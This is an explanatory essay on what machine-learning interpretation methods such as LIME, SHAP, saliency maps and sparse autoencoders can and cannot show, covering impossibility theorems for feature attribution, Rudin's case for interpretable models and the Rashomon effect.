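# What machine-learning interpretation methods can and cannot reveal, and why expert knowledge is still needed

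## What interpretation methods show and what transparency would require

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using internal settings learned from data rather than rules that a programmer wrote. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda on AI safety, gives a similar definition. Each input consists of features, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel. During training, an algorithm compares the model's outputs with known answers and adjusts the settings, a large set of numbers called parameters, to reduce the errors. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model applies them to new cases.

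Anyone who has a copy of a model can print out every parameter, but the printout seldom explains anything. In a credit score that adds up five features with five weights, each weight has its own meaning. A neural network, by contrast, consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer. The image classifier in Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) has about four million weights in its last layer alone, which connects 4,096 neurons to scores for 1,000 image classes. Each weight's contribution depends on the picture and on all the weights in earlier layers. Training doesn't label the weights either, since it optimizes only for low error. As Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, even computer scientists struggle to understand why such systems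 give a certain output for a given input.

Interpretation methods attempt to close this gap. They take a trained model and return something small enough to read, such as a list of scores, a heat map, a curve or a verbal label. This small size makes the result useful but can make it less faithful to the model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced one of the most popular methods, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) acknowledged that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model itself.

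### Kinds of method

An interpretable model has a decision rule that a person can read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules, so in principle it needs no separate explanation. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." For other models, a separate procedure can produce a post-hoc explanation after training. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if a simplified stand-in matched an opaque model in every respect, the model would no longer be opaque, so a post-hoc stand-in either differs from the original or has unknown accuracy.

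The label "interpretable" is still a claim that needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make this point in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* with the example of attention, the weights many language models use to combine information from different words. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later tests cast doubt on that view.

Methods also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as the rejection of a loan application, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all cases. Both can be correct even when they differ, because a feature that matters a great deal overall may play no part in a particular case.

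Interpretation methods also differ in the access they need. Model-agnostic methods use only inputs and outputs, so they work on any model, including one behind a company's web interface. Other methods need the model's parameters or activations. "Model-agnostic" is easy to confuse with "domain-agnostic", which matters more for the question of expertise. A domain-agnostic method runs in the same way whatever the data are about. All six methods below are domain-agnostic in their usual form, including those that use the model's parameters or activations. The same code produces a heat map for a chest X-ray and for a holiday photograph, and nothing in it distinguishes a lung from a label in the corner of the X-ray.

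| Method | What the reader receives | Scope | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for a few words or image patches | One prediction | Outputs only |
| SHAP | A score for each feature | One prediction | Outputs and reference data; some faster versions use the internals |
| Gradient saliency map | A heat map | One image and one class | Derivatives, hence the parameters |
| Partial dependence plot | A curve of average output | All cases, one or two features | Outputs and a dataset |
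| Neuron visualisation | Images that activate a neuron strongly | One neuron | Internals |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features, usually with labels | One site inside the model | Activations |

### How the six methods work

LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to a complicated one near a single input. It first breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing, and records the model's output for each. Finally, it fits a linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and allowing only a small number of non-zero coefficients, which serve as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged limits when they introduced the method. A list of patches cannot express that a model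 calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, and a linear fit may be poor if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input.

The same paper contains a type of example that recurs throughout the literature. A classifier distinguished newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The word is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is unrelated to the real task. Measuring accuracy could not reveal the shortcut, because the held-back messages contained the same cue. LIME listed the words, but people had to use what they already knew to recognize that the words have nothing to do with religion.

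SHAP belongs to the same family of attributions, methods that give each feature a score for its contribution to an output. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose one reveals the features of a case one at a time. Before the first, the expected output is the average over some reference set, which serves as the baseline. Each newly revealed feature moves the expectation, and after the last one it equals the model's actual output. How far a feature moves it can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. For a model $f$ with a set $F$ of $M$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

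$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad v(S) = E[f(z) \mid z_S].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$.

A model with two features is enough to see the formula at work. Let $f = 0.5 + 0.3\,x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independently −1 or +1 with equal chance, and take the case (1, 1), for which the output is 0.8. With nothing revealed, the expected output is 0.5. With only $x_1 = 1$ revealed it is still 0.5, because $x_2$ is as likely to lower the output as to raise it, and the same holds for $x_2$ alone. With both revealed it is 0.8. There are two orders, each with weight one half, so

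$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.5-0.5) + \tfrac12(0.8-0.5) = 0.15,$$

and by symmetry $\phi_2 = 0.15$. The scores add up as they should: 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.8.

The arithmetic is exact, but the scores do not determine how a model responds when a feature changes. The model $0.5 + 0.15\,x_1 + 0.15\,x_2$ also has output 0.8 at (1, 1), average 0.5 and scores of 0.15 each. Switching $x_1$ to −1 lowers its output to 0.5, but lowers the first model's to 0.2. General proofs also show that models with identical explanations can respond differently to the same change. Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP's way of dividing the output is the only additive one with three reasonable properties: the scores sum to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves that feature's contribution as large or larger. This result determines the scores once one has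 decided how to treat absent features, but it does not make them predictions of what happens when a feature changes. In practice, $v(S)$ is also hard to compute, and common approximations assume that features are independent, which is true in this example but rarely in hospital records.

Gradient saliency maps measure how sensitive a class score is to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass through the network, then kept the size of each derivative and dropped its sign. For colour images they used the largest value among the colour channels. The brightest spots on the map are the pixels where a small change would move the score most. The method replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around one image, which is accurate only near that image. Sensitivity also differs from a feature's share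 of the output. In the two-feature model, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ at (1, 1) is 0.3, twice the SHAP score. The maps do contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a public competition and reached a 46.4% error rate with a network trained only on image labels, against 29.9% for the winner, which had object locations to train on.

A partial dependence plot describes the model over a whole dataset. To find the height of the curve at age 60, one sets everybody's age to 60, leaves their other features alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other ages gives the curve. Averaging can hide a feature's effect. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose by 5 for each unit of one feature if another feature was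 positive, and fell by 5 if it was negative. The plot for a model fitted to these data was nearly flat, as it is for the two-feature model above, although the feature mattered in every case. They proposed drawing one curve per case. Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, describes another problem that arises when features are correlated. A plot of walking speed against height will include imaginary people who are two metres tall and weigh under 50 kilograms, and the model's outputs for them count as much as any others in the average.

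Neuron visualisation examines the parts of a network rather than its inputs. One version collects the images in a dataset that activate a given neuron most. The other starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Without constraints, the second method produces high-frequency patterns that resemble nothing, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. Google Research's announcement of *Feature Visualization* (2017) described a progression through the layers of an image network from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects. The article itself, by Olah and colleagues (2017), is more cautious about interpreting single pictures. In one example, a synthetic image suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads, but more varied images suggested that it responded to fur texture. A photograph of a spoon with a similar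 texture and colour also activated it. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

Sparse autoencoders are a response to neurons of this last kind. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, started from the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes a list $x$ of activations from one place in the model, whose own parameters stay frozen, rewrites it as a list $c$ of coefficients for a larger set of learned features, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

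$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilding and the second, with strength $\alpha$, pushes most coefficients to zero. Each activation list thus becomes a combination of a few learned features. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists two usual ways to find out what they stand for: look for the inputs that activate them most, or change them and observe the model.

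The training objective contains nothing about meaning, and the features are labelled after training. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4, describe each learned feature from text samples that activated it, then use the description to predict the feature's activations on other text. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five learned features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description that scored −0.11, "actions performed by a subject or object", reads as smoothly as the others. On average, learned features scored well above single neurons in the early layers but had little advantage in the last.

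### What "transparency" asks for

People who ask for a transparent model may want different things. Lipton (2018) separated these demands in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and his analysis remains a good guide to what the methods above could deliver even if they worked perfectly.

The strictest requirement, which Lipton called simulatability, is that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. The two-feature model meets it. Size matters more than model type, so a compact neural network may be easier to simulate than a very deep decision tree or a rule list of many pages. Decomposability is less strict and requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning, even if nobody can hold the whole model in mind. Linear models seem to meet this requirement, but Lipton warned that their weights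 can be fragile. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training can be proven to converge to a unique solution for linear models, but no comparable guarantee was available for deep networks.

The six methods offer rather little transparency by these standards. None lets a person work through a large network step by step, and none explains how training arrived at the parameters. Sparse autoencoders aim at a form of decomposability, since they look for internal parts that have a describable meaning. LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots summarise a model's behaviour without describing its mechanism. Lipton therefore put post-hoc explanations in a separate category. He accepted that they may give useful information,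 and that people explain their own decisions in much the same way. He objected to calling a model interpretable without saying in which sense.

Transparency also depends on the audience. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish models that are opaque to developers, to scientists in the field and to lay users. A programmer can read a ten-line rule list over features named V1 to V20, but a physician cannot use it without knowing what each feature measures, how the hospital records it and whether a link with the disease makes medical sense. No interpretation method supplies this knowledge.

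### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. An explanation can therefore have either property without the other. The list with "Posting" and "Host" was implausible as a way to recognise atheism but, as far as anyone could tell, a fair account of the classifier. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case of all may be a judge seeing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning.

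Expert approval is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. An unfaithful explanation can also help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, though the highlighting reflects nothing about how the model works. An expert's sense that an explanation looks right can even do harm. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that explanations that agree with what users already believe can create a false sense of security.

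Faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation leaves something out, so a long enough search will find inputs for which it doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider it unproductive to keep proving that one method after another is not strictly faithful, and they ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs. This seems right for practical purposes, but whoever relies on an explanation then has to show that it is faithful enough for that use.

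### Three inferences from an explanation

Readers seldom stop at the explanation itself. They go on to draw conclusions of three kinds, each of which needs its own evidence.

The most immediate inference is from the explanation to the part of the model it describes. A reader who sees a high weight on "Posting" infers that the word pushed this message towards the atheism class. The reader can check this by deleting the word and running the classifier again. The check is harder for a neuron or a learned feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four achievements that are easily confused: recovering the structure that is really there, describing a learned feature well enough to predict its behaviour, identifying computations that the model actually uses, and being useful for some task. A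 learned feature may help to steer a model's output and still play no such part when the model runs without intervention.

Readers then generalize from that part to the whole model. Because the newsgroup classifier used "Posting" in one message, they might infer that it relies on message headers in general. But 78% of the training messages did not contain the word, so the classifier had to decide those on other grounds. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the headers, it used the names of frequent contributors instead, which one explanation could not have revealed. The inference is riskiest when the explanation is reassuring, because a model can produce a sensible-looking heat map for one X-ray and still use a shortcut on others.

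The remaining inference is from the model to the world, and it can fail even when the explanation is faithful and complete. Molnar points out that a partial dependence plot has a causal interpretation for the model, because one changes a feature and observes the prediction, but not necessarily for the real world. Lipton gives the example of a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it might label everything orange a basketball and still score well on held-out pictures. A perfect explanation of that classifier would show that it relies on colour. Colour does identify basketballs in the dataset, but one has to know something about basketballs to see that it does not reliably identify them elsewhere.

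## What theorems and formal arguments establish

Two of the small models described above have identical SHAP scores at the same input but respond differently when a feature changes. One such pair proves little, because any method can fail on a contrived case and still work well elsewhere. A theorem covers every model of a given type, but what the results below mean for practice depends largely on their definitions and assumptions.

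### Attributions and what-if questions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, there is no general justification for reading an attribution as the answer to a what-if question. Such questions include whether a higher income would raise a rejected applicant's score, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the prediction. People commonly read attributions this way. The paper cites a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

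The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_{j} \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)].$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients averages the model's gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. Both properties sound desirable, and they are part of why many people consider these methods more reliable than a plain gradient.

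Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about the model near the case at hand, for instance that the output rises with income and that it falls. The user sees the attribution and decides whether to reject the first hypothesis, if necessary by tossing a coin. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both figures refer to the worst case, that is, to whichever model in each group gives the user's rule the most trouble. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects with a fixed probability $\tau$ achieves a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better combination:

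$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}.$$

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and we want to explain the prediction at 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at $f(0) - E[f(X)]$. The model $f(x) = x$ outputs 0 at this point and averages 0 overall, so its attribution is 0. The same holds for $-x$ and for the constant 0, although the first model rises, the second falls and the third is flat. If a user who sees a score of 0 rejects "rising" with probability $\tau$, they correctly keep it with probability $1-\tau$ when the model is $x$ and correctly reject it with probability $\tau$ when the model is $-x$. The two guaranteed rates therefore cannot add up to more than 1.

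A careful reader might treat zero as a special score and trust the others. But one can produce any other score by bending the model away from the case. Consider

$$f(x) = x - 3.125\,\max(0, |x| - 0.2).$$

This model equals $x$ between −0.2 and 0.2. Its values are lower outside that range, so its average is −1 and its attribution at 0 is +1. Replacing the first $x$ by $-x$ gives a second model that also has an attribution of +1 at 0 but decreases around 0. A positive attribution at a point therefore doesn't show whether the model increases or decreases there.

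The general proof constructs counterexamples of the same kind for any feature of any case, using linearity to reduce a model with many features to the one that matters. It assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

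The difficulty comes from the baseline. The scores in a complete attribution must add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over others, so they depend partly on how the model behaves far from this case. A plain gradient has no baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it can reliably distinguish models that respond to a sufficiently small change in a feature from models that do not, but this guarantee does not extend to larger changes.

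The failure also occurs outside the worst case. For a family of one-feature polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient and a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test cases. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded the output. They then checked how well the attributions predicted whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

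SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for a gradient to describe their behavior fairly well even some distance from the input being explained. They saw no way to know in advance which method would suit a task without strong additional knowledge about the data and the model.

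Their alternative is to query the model repeatedly. To test whether a watermark affects the output, a user can vary the watermark's pixels at random and check whether the output changes. For ten pixels, and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect of more than 1% from a 5% change, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features the user varies together, and the user must first think of testing the watermark.

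### What the reader has to know beforehand

The guarantee for repeated queries depends on a limit to how fast the model's output can change. Without that limit, the output could have a narrow spike between any two queries. The same limit does not make complete and linear attributions reliable, but it raises the more general question of what a user must already know about a model before an explanation of it can support any conclusion.

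*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines an informative explanation relative to what the user already knows. The user knows that the model belongs to some class, such as all decision trees of depth five or less, and has seen its output for one case. Many models in the class would give that output, but only some would also receive the same explanation, so the explanation narrows the set of possible models. The explanation is informative if it also narrows the possible behaviour on other cases. More precisely, there must be a positive probability, over a random sample of cases, that the explanation rules out some pattern of outputs on the sample that was possible before.

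An explanation can rule out some models and still fail to meet this low standard. A decision tree gives the same output for all cases in the same leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at a given point excludes only trees that split exactly at that point. The remaining trees can still produce any pattern of outputs on a random sample, so the user has learned nothing about how the tree treats other cases.

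Suppose now that a smooth model with one feature has a gradient of 2 at an applicant's current value, and the applicant wants to know what half a unit more would do. The natural guess is a rise of 1. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, nothing supports the guess: the slope may turn around just beyond the current value, and the output half a unit away could be anything. Suppose instead that the second derivative is never larger than 1 in size. The slope can then drift by no more than 1 per unit, and

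$$\bigl|\,f(x_0+0.5) - f(x_0) - 2 \times 0.5\,\bigr| \;\le\; \tfrac12 \times 1 \times 0.5^2 = 0.125.$$

The change lies between 0.875 and 1.125. If the bound were 10 instead of 1, the range would be −0.25 to 2.25, and the applicant could not tell whether the output would rise.

A limit on the slope itself doesn't make the gradient informative in the same way. If the user knows that the slope never exceeds 3 in size, they can conclude that the output will move by at most 1.5 in either direction. But this follows from the limit alone, so the gradient adds nothing to it.

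Günther and colleagues proved general versions of these statements. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, for those with bounded gradients and for all polynomials. They become informative when the gradients are bounded and can change only at a limited rate. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative when the maximum depth is known. SHAP scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the case being explained. A deep enough tree can produce any outputs on a finite sample using leaves so small that the scores stay exactly the same.

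A similar result holds for counterfactual explanations, which give a changed version of the case that would have received the opposite decision. Such an explanation is informative even for complicated models if it gives the nearest such case, because every closer case must receive the original decision. In practice, software searches for a near case but cannot guarantee that it has found the nearest. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results for gradients, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals hold for any finite number of them, and presenting the explanations better cannot supply the missing information.

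These results show that what we can learn from an explanation depends on what we already know about the model. In the example, getting a usable range for the change requires both the slope of 2 and a bound on the second derivative. A developer who provides a gradient or a list of SHAP scores without information about the model's complexity has therefore given only part of an explanation. Günther and colleagues recommend that explanations include such information, for example how stable or complex the decision function is.

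The theorems require knowledge of the model, so they don't show that explanations should go to experts in the field. A cardiologist may know that the risk of stroke rises smoothly with blood pressure, but a trained model can depart from this pattern, for instance with a sudden drop in predicted risk at a value where the training data happened to contain few strokes. A cardiologist who reads a gradient as if the model were as smooth as the physiology has assumed what needs checking. The bounds the theorems require come from the model's construction, such as a maximum tree depth, or from a training method that enforces them. Knowledge of the field can be built into the model in the same way. For example, a cardiologist can tell the developers that predicted risk should never fall as blood pressure rises, and they can train a model that obeys this constraint.

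### All possible models and trained models

Neither theorem shows that a particular explanation of a particular trained model is wrong. The bound of Bilodeau and colleagues holds across all the models in a rich class, but training does not pick from that class at random. As they acknowledge, if training on real data tends to produce functions that vary gently, an attribution might be a decent guide most of the time, even though nobody can guarantee it. Their experiments count against this possibility for SHAP and integrated gradients, but only for fairly small networks, changes to one feature at a time and two specific questions. Neither question is about how a method divides the gap between an output and the average. For a user who only wants to know that, the scores are correct by definition.

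Günther and colleagues count a behaviour as possible unless the user can rule it out with certainty. After a thousand explanations that all suggest a smooth model, the user still cannot rule out an erratic one, but may have good reason to think it unlikely. There is not yet a theory of such probable conclusions. Their results also cover only tabular data, and they accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or finding bugs. The problem arises in high-risk uses, where recipients expect to rely on the explanation.

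The positive results need the same caution. In the proof for decision trees, a tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so the explanation is guaranteed to restrict the tree's behaviour only when the sample has more than $2^K$ cases. That means more than 32 cases at depth 5 and more than a billion at depth 30. A known limit on depth can therefore make SHAP scores informative in the formal sense without making them useful. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

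### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If an explanation's value depends on what people know about the model's form, one remedy is to choose a form they can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), one of the best-known criticisms of post-hoc explanation.

Like Afroogh and colleagues, Rudin holds that a stand-in cannot match an opaque model everywhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user generally cannot tell which cases those are. Even a stand-in that matched every output might use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended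 on race. Rudin argues that this did not follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. A stand-in can therefore use race to reproduce scores computed from other features.

Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, so an explanation that matched the model on every input would have the same complexity as the model. The theorem does not show how often the two differ or whether those inputs matter, and Rao also shows that an explanation limited to one region of inputs can be much simpler than one that covers them all. Because complexity depends on the shortest program and not on the model's stored size, a network with millions of parameters that has learned a three-line rule has an exact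 three-line explanation.

Rudin's other main claim is that opaque models often have no advantage over interpretable ones. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. Rudin accepts that such models take more computation to build, and more expertise, because someone who knows the field has to decide which features are meaningful and what counts as interpretable.

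The effort can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from records that included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains, because doing so exposed errors in the dataset and false assumptions about how the data had been produced. Rudin recalled in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that a black-box method had earlier led to repair suggestions that made no sense, whereas the power engineers could troubleshoot the simple models. This is a participant's account rather than a controlled comparison, but it shows how expertise can help. The engineers could see what the model relied on, and they knew enough about cables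 and manholes to object.

### Many good models with different explanations

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that a dataset often permits many different models of about equal accuracy. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four accounts of the same murder conflict. Rudin starts from this observation to explain why models that are both accurate and simple exist so often.

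Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate the effect with credit data from FICO, the main US credit-scoring company. They trained several kinds of model to predict loan defaults, then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss, the measure of error used in training, increased. The last three columns below give the increase for three of the 23 features.

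| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The models' accuracies differ by no more than the variation between test sets, but the models differ substantially in which features they rely on. Logistic regression depends heavily on how much revolving credit a person uses, while the additive model does not need that feature. Each row may well describe its own model faithfully, but the reason given to a rejected applicant would depend on which model the lender trained. A researcher who concluded from the boosted trees that recent inquiries have little to do with default would be mistaking a property of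 one model for a property of borrowers.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem with a computer-checked proof. Suppose two features are strongly correlated, and retraining can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change with retraining, so a ranking that never changes is unfaithful to at least one of the models. The remaining option is to declare a tie, which gives up the requirement that the ranking cover every pair of features. Caraker and colleagues call this requirement completeness, a word Bilodeau and colleagues use for an unrelated property. Caraker and colleagues also wrongly summarise Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

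A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but it produced ties between interchangeable features. An expert in the field may find a tie more sensible than a ranking. If two laboratory values measure the same thing, it makes no medical difference which one matters more to the prediction.

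Rudin and colleagues regard the multiplicity of good models as mostly good news, because it makes simple models easier to find. If the good models form a region in a space of functions, and every complicated model lies within a small distance $\delta$ of a simpler one, then a region with room for four separate balls of radius $\delta$ contains at least four simple models, one in each ball. The argument depends on simple models closely approximating complicated ones, an assumption they consider reasonable for decision trees. On the FICO data, a tree with seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy, the same as an eight-layer neural network.

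Noise helps explain why the region is often large. Semenova and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisy outcomes make models more likely to fit accidents of the training data, and that analysts respond by using simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of models perform about equally well. The paper also proves directly that, for one kind of linear regression, adding noise to the features enlarges this share. The broader argument is less strict because it depends on analysts choosing simpler classes, which they usually do but don't have to.

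Multiplicity also lets experts choose among models. Newer algorithms can list all the good models of a simple type, and interactive tools let users search the list for one that agrees with their knowledge of the field. One such list, for a dataset on reoffending, contains 1,365 decision trees. Given a similar list for medical data, a physician could discard every tree in which a dangerous symptom lowers the predicted risk, with little or no loss of accuracy. But because the listed models are about equally accurate, an expert who chooses among them based on a mistaken belief will not discover the mistake from the data.

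### Readers' expertise and large models

The physician given a rule list over features named V1 to V20 illustrates a general objection to Rudin's proposal. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue that transparency is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because the label "interpretable" presupposes a reader with technical and domain knowledge. People can misread even a small decision tree. In a study they cite, users tended to pick the feature at the top of a tree as the most important, which is not necessarily correct.

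Sokol and Vogt also question the sharp line between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. If a decision tree is too large to take in, a separate procedure can extract the few rules that apply to a given case. This explanation is post-hoc, yet exactly true to the model. Rudin would probably accept much of this, since she has insisted that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and depends on the domain. The remaining difference is one of emphasis, as Rudin's argument is about getting a true description of the model, while Sokol and Vogt ask who can use that description.

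In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin sets a more serious limit: the claim that simple models match complicated ones applies only to noisy problems, in which the features do not determine the outcome. Two borrowers with the same records may behave differently, so no model can predict defaults perfectly, whereas a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin counts computer vision and language among the problems with little noise and states that enormously complex neural networks dominate both. The argument from multiplicity therefore gives no reason to expect that a short rule list could replace a language model.

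Some interpretable designs for images already existed when Rudin first argued for interpretable models. One network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical parts from training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow species, and it was about as accurate as the network it was based on. But few interpretable designs existed for large language models. Developers trained the most capable model they could and left explaining it for later, so advice to use an interpretable model instead had no practical application.

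A recent project at the company Guide Labs attempts to change this. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, and added requirements for interpretability to its training. They first assembled a library of over 33,000 concepts, from broad themes such as sports to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting, and labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with them. Between the body of the network and its output layer they placed a module that represents the text in terms of these concepts. The score $\ell_y$ of each candidate token $y$ is then a sum,

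$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts do not account for. A sparse autoencoder also describes activations as combinations of labelled parts, but researchers add it to a finished model. In Steerling-8B the output passes through the concept module, so the contributions belong to the actual computation, and turning a concept up or down has an effect on the scores that one can calculate in advance.

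Training also addressed the problem of missing inputs. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked words, so when a user masks a word to measure its importance, the model receives the kind of input it was trained on. With an ordinary model, removing a word or replacing it with an arbitrary value may create an input unlike anything in the training data, and the change in output may reflect that strangeness more than the word's importance.

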